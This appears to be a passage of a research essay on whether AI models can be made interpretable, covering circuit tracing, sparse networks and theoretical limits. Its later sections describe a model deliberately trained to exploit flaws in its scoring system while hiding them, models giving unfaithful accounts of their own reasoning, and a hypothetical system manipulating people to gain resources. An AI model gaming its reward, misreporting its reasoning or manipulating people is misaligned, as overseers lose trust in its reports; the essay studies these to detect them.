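Developers who can't predict what a model will learn might instead design it so that it can't learn certain things, or so that people can easily see what it has learned. In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer proposes writing the algorithms of intelligence directly rather than letting gradient descent produce them. The algorithms would stay the same, and only the system's *world model*, its stored knowledge of the world, would change. Mayer thinks that if people understood how the system builds its world model, they could ensure that every world model it builds has certain properties.

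A critic in the discussion, presumably Steven Byrnes since he refers to Byrnes's posts as his own, replies that the project will never be finished if programmers have to enter facts such as "tires are black" by hand. But if a learning algorithm finds the facts, he argues, the result will be an enormous store of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36", and the system's goals will refer to entities that nobody can identify.

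Mayer replies that such a store would already be easier to understand than a neural network, and that general rules could make it easier still. For example, programmers have a rule against the "goto" command, which makes a program jump to another line. The rule makes programs easier to follow whatever they are about.

Byrnes accepts that one format may be somewhat easier to read than another, but he doesn't think this has much to do with safety. He thinks safety depends on things like whether a system advises people or manipulates them, and that how it stores its knowledge doesn't determine this. As a test that requires no new technology, he suggests assuming that the world model is a *Bayes net*, a diagram of facts connected by probabilities, and thinking for as long as you like about what this implies for safety. He expects the answer to be "very little".

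Mayer and Byrnes also disagree about modular addition. Mayer points out that ordinary code for it is much clearer than a network that adds with waves. Byrnes objects that this code contains no learned numbers, which is unrealistic for a system that has to cope with the world. He would compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one written in 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The second is slightly easier to understand, but not by enough to matter. His objection is similar to Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons.

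Mayer's more specific proposals are to give a system only the concepts it needs for its task, so that it can't reason about manipulating people, and to limit how many steps ahead it can plan. Byrnes replies that an algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street will learn about people too. Manipulating people would help even a system whose only goal was to design better solar cells, because it could get more resources for experiments that way. As for planning, nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and it may take fewer than the plan the designers intended.

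These are good replies to the proposals, but they don't establish the general claim. Structure can rule out learning some things, since a single neuron can't learn XOR. Byrnes compares the hope of finding a safe design by understanding intelligence to the hope that string theory will provide a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can dismiss the hope for a perpetual motion machine because they know that energy is conserved, but nobody has an equally solid law about AI systems. Byrnes's argument also leaves some room for Mayer. He says that people could try to find the concept of manipulation in a world model but would have trouble interpreting the model. A more readable format would make it easier to interpret.

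Researchers can measure how much a format can help. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, tested a rule similar to the ban on "goto". Training forced most of the weights to be zero, so each part of the network was connected to only a few others. The rule did not specify what the network should learn. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could carry out each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss. When the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else in place, the network became much worse at the task, which showed that it depended on that circuit.

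*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time. This isn't true of ordinary networks, where one weight may belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

Sparse networks have only part of the language ability of ordinary ones, and they need far more computing to reach the same loss. A 16-fold reduction also helps less in a large model, because a sixteenth of the 49 billion weights that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for each token is still about 3 billion. This comparison is rough, because the experiments measured circuits for single tasks.

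So Mayer is right that a rule about structure can make learned content easier to read without anyone deciding in advance what that content will be. But the results don't address Byrnes's main point. Having few connections doesn't prevent a network from learning to manipulate people, and the tasks in these experiments were far simpler than telling manipulation from advice. Sparsity might help people find a circuit for manipulation if they knew what to look for.

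The OpenAI researchers also tried to avoid the loss of ability. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between the two, so that a mixture of layers from both could still predict text well. If this worked for large models, people could study the more readable sparse network and keep using the more capable ordinary one. They would still have to show that the two networks reach their answers in the same way, since good predictions from a mixture of layers don't prove it.

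## Whether the architecture and all the weights are enough

Developers who can't predict what training will produce can still examine the result. The full-description view holds that the architecture and the trained weights are enough to understand a model, however it was trained. Lillicrap and Kording conceded that complete access makes a network far easier to study than a brain. But two years earlier, Kording had complete access to a microprocessor and learned surprisingly little from it.

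### A chip that people already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

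They chose a processor because people already know what a good explanation of one looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A useful method should lead towards this description.

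One experiment disabled the transistors one at a time. The loss of any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and the loss of any of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as one step of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. But a neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that some of its parts were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

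The other methods also found real patterns, but gave little idea of how the chip works.

| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that track brightness closely | The examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
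| Average the activity over each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some true influences between parts | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

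The record was complete, so lack of data can't explain these results. They count against the hope that standard analysis will produce understanding from a full description, but not against the full-description view itself, since engineers do understand this chip. Engineers know what to look for because they have concepts such as binary addition. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who understood binary numbers well and could control the inputs to one part of the chip might be able to find an adder there. They also acknowledge that they made the analysis harder by recording only the start of three games. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

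Language models are harder to understand than a processor in one way, because nobody designed their learned procedures and those procedures may have no tidy hierarchy. But researchers also have an advantage, because a language model's weights contain both the learned procedures and much of the information those procedures use, whereas the rules of Donkey Kong are on a cartridge, not in the processor.

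### Replacing the parts that people can't read

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so listing which neurons are active explains very little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed to get around this. It has six steps:

1. The researchers train a set of features to reproduce what the model's neurons contribute at each layer. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few are active at a time, which makes it easier to say what each one stands for.
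2. They put the features in place of the neurons. In a test on an 18-layer model, the largest replacement preferred the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or found very easy.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add correction terms that make up the difference between the features and the neurons. They also copy the original's attention fractions and hold them fixed.
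4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, and draw the result as a graph.
5. They delete the less important features, which typically removes nine tenths of them and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then sort the remaining features into groups with similar meanings.
6. They weaken or strengthen these groups in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

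The fourth step is simple arithmetic, because a contribution is the earlier feature's activity times the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature with activity 2 has a connection of 1.5 to a later feature, and another with activity 1 has a connection of −0.5 to the same later feature. They contribute 3 and −0.5. If the correction term adds 0.3, the later feature receives 2.8, and the researchers can explain all but the 0.3.

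After the third step, the patched model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. That evidence has to come from the sixth step.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with 30 million features. In one test, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as reasoning in two steps. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about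 Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

We learn far more from this than from disabling a transistor, because many kinds of damage can stop a game from starting, but few would change "Austin" to the one city the explanation predicts.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

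The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the last digits in that sum are 9 and 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as the explanation implies.

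They also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph for this prompt contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

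The model gave this account after it had answered. A model that writes out its working first can read the carried 1 and use it, as the theorems about chain of thought allow. But written working can be misleading too. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included a hint that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint by dividing 4 by 5.

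### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say this share is hard to measure precisely, and it could be quite different for ordinary use because they picked the prompts themselves. They published only successful cases, and say that even these cover a small fraction of what goes on in the model.

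The method's largest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It holds the attention fractions fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. The graph for the cosine problem, for example, doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, part of the computation changed which words the model attended to, and the method couldn't detect this.

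The features are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model wrote rhyming couplets. In only about half the poems, they found features for a rhyme word, such as "rabbit", before the model began the line that would end with it. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned in ways their features don't capture.

Even a pruned graph for a single token can have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers produced the short accounts above by grouping the features by hand and leaving out what seemed unimportant. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

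### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, the *Jacobian lens*, for studying which concepts a model has available rather than tracing individual steps. Researchers use it to look for internal activity that makes the model more likely to say a certain word, immediately or later.

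The lens averages this effect over a thousand prompts. Suppose strengthening one pattern of activity raises the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three contexts. The average is 2, so the lens would label the pattern "spider". Suppose another pattern raises the score by 6 in one context and lowers it by 3 in the other two. Its average is zero, so the lens would not label it "spider", although it has a large effect each time. The lens finds concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, and is designed to leave out activity that affects a word only in particular contexts.

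When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted to five, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether such concepts matter, the researchers suppressed everything the lens can detect. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

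They also used the lens to predict the effect of a new kind of training. If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to express, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it reasons when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and when the researchers removed the corresponding activity, most of the improvement disappeared. An explanation of a finished model had helped them predict an effect that was not apparent from the training method alone.

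The lens also misses most of what the model represents. It can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, though the researchers have extensions for longer ones, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on checking the results outside Anthropic.

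### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even with a perfect description of a network, we might be unable to choose between different explanations of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

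Their first search started with circuits. They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR by themselves. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Two interpretations can fit a neuron's numbers perfectly and still give the neuron different roles. For example, a neuron whose sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2 represents OR if we count every sum above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2.

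The second search started with algorithms. Different procedures can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1, but not both. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two such procedures. They counted a match as perfect only if changing the neurons' activity always had the same effect on the output as changing that step in the procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

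Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit search rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

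The circuit counts probably exaggerate the problem. A part that can compute XOR by itself may not be the part the whole network uses, and a network with spare capacity can contain many such parts. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they come from changing the activity inside the network and observing the result, which is the same kind of evidence that supports the account of Dallas and Austin.

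Méloux and colleagues caution that language models are very different from their tiny networks, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale should show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The dispute over whether networks add using the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm shows that researchers can describe the same network differently even after careful study, though new measurements did narrow the options.

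### Whether a simple explanation must fail

A second limit applies even if only one explanation fits. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about it somewhere.

The theorem treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is another function, g, that tries to give the same outputs. The complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it correctly for every input. The theorem states that if

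K(g) < K(f) − c

then f(x) and g(x) differ for at least one input x. The constant c depends only on the kind of computer that runs the programs.

To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But then f couldn't be more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works without the constant, as long as we measure the complexity of both functions on the same computer.

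Because the theorem follows directly from the definitions, it establishes less than it may seem to. A simpler description must fail on "at least one input", but that could mean exactly one. If a calculator adds correctly except that it gives 94 for 36 + 59, then "it adds" is simpler than a full description and fails on one sum, but it is still an excellent explanation of the calculator.

The theorem is also about the length of a program, not how hard the program is to understand. Rao equates the two when he describes this complexity as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function. AlphaZero is a reason to doubt that they are the same. Its training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training describe it exactly, and far more briefly than its weights do, but they don't make its play any easier to understand.

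Rao makes the stronger claim that, for a function with random outputs, an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This can't be right, as an example with 20 yes-or-no input variables shows. The table has 1,048,576 entries, and a program that stored three quarters of them and answered 0 for the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of all inputs. Rao's argument works for explanations less than about a sixth as long as the table. But trained networks are useful because they have picked up regularities, so results about random functions apply to them only loosely.

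### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a more radical conclusion. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an *expert system*, a program built from if-then rules that human experts supply.
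4. Expert systems have proved much weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, and what they leave out is exactly what makes it valuable.

The history behind the fourth step is accurate. In the 1980s, developers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, but the programs worked well only in narrow fields. Experts know much that they can't put into words. Cheng's example is a cook in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox perfectly but couldn't write down how the right cut depends on the blade, the joint and the angle of his wrist. This is a good reason to expect a complete set of rules for a language model to be extremely long.

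But the argument depends on what "readable" means. A language model already runs as a program on a digital computer, and a person can read any one of its operations. If that makes the program readable, then it is a readable set of rules as capable as the model, and the fourth step is false. If "readable" means that people can grasp the rules as a whole, the failure of expert systems shows only that nobody managed to write good enough rules by interviewing experts. Such rules might still exist, and researchers might find them by studying a model that works.

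The conclusion wouldn't follow even if complete explanation were impossible. At most, some of what the model does would have no explanation, and that part might or might not be valuable. The explained part can be valuable. Small transformers learned to do regression with a method that researchers later identified as gradient descent, and this discovery didn't make the models any worse at regression.

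Cheng also argues that human language and logic use separate symbols, whereas a model's internal states are continuous, so any description of them loses something essential. But people often describe continuous things exactly. For example, the two formulas for adding angles, which the clock method uses, describe every point on a circle. Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that models can't explain themselves. The theorem limits what formal systems can prove, but it doesn't prevent a program from describing itself, and programmers have written programs that print their own complete code.

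### Explanations that serve a purpose

Cheng accepts that partial explanations are worth having, especially where they reveal dangerous behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar position, that an explanation need not be the only correct one if it lets people predict or control the system. Rao's theorem doesn't rule out such explanations, because it applies only to those that match the system exactly on every input. An explanation that covers fewer inputs, or that may sometimes be wrong, can be much simpler.

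Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. The two AND neurons gave the same outputs, so only someone who planned to change a threshold needed to know which was which.

Some of the explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku pass such a test. If the model's working on the cosine problem came from the hint, a different hint should lead to different working. Lindsey and colleagues varied the hint, and the working consistently ended at the answer the hint suggested. Making that prediction didn't require a complete account of the model.

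They also studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system used for its training. Documents in its training data said that this system gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often added such a verse, though nobody had directly trained it to do so, and training had discouraged it from mentioning the flaws. The researchers found features for these flaws that were active in nearly all its conversations. Suppressing them cut the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

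The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another supposed preference of the scoring system. The features for the flaws had only a weak effect here, and most of the influence came from other paths that favoured chocolate in any recipe. Suppressing the features still changed this one answer to "vegetables", but removing the habit altogether would also require dealing with the other paths.

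In both examples, the researchers had a good idea of what they were looking for. Partial explanations are much less useful for showing that something is absent. In a version of the cosine problem without a hint, Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign that the model had calculated anything before it wrote down a value, but they say it may have done so in ways their method can't detect. Similarly, a few features and a successful intervention can show that a model has a hidden goal, but to show that it has none, researchers would have to know that the parts they can't yet explain don't contain one.
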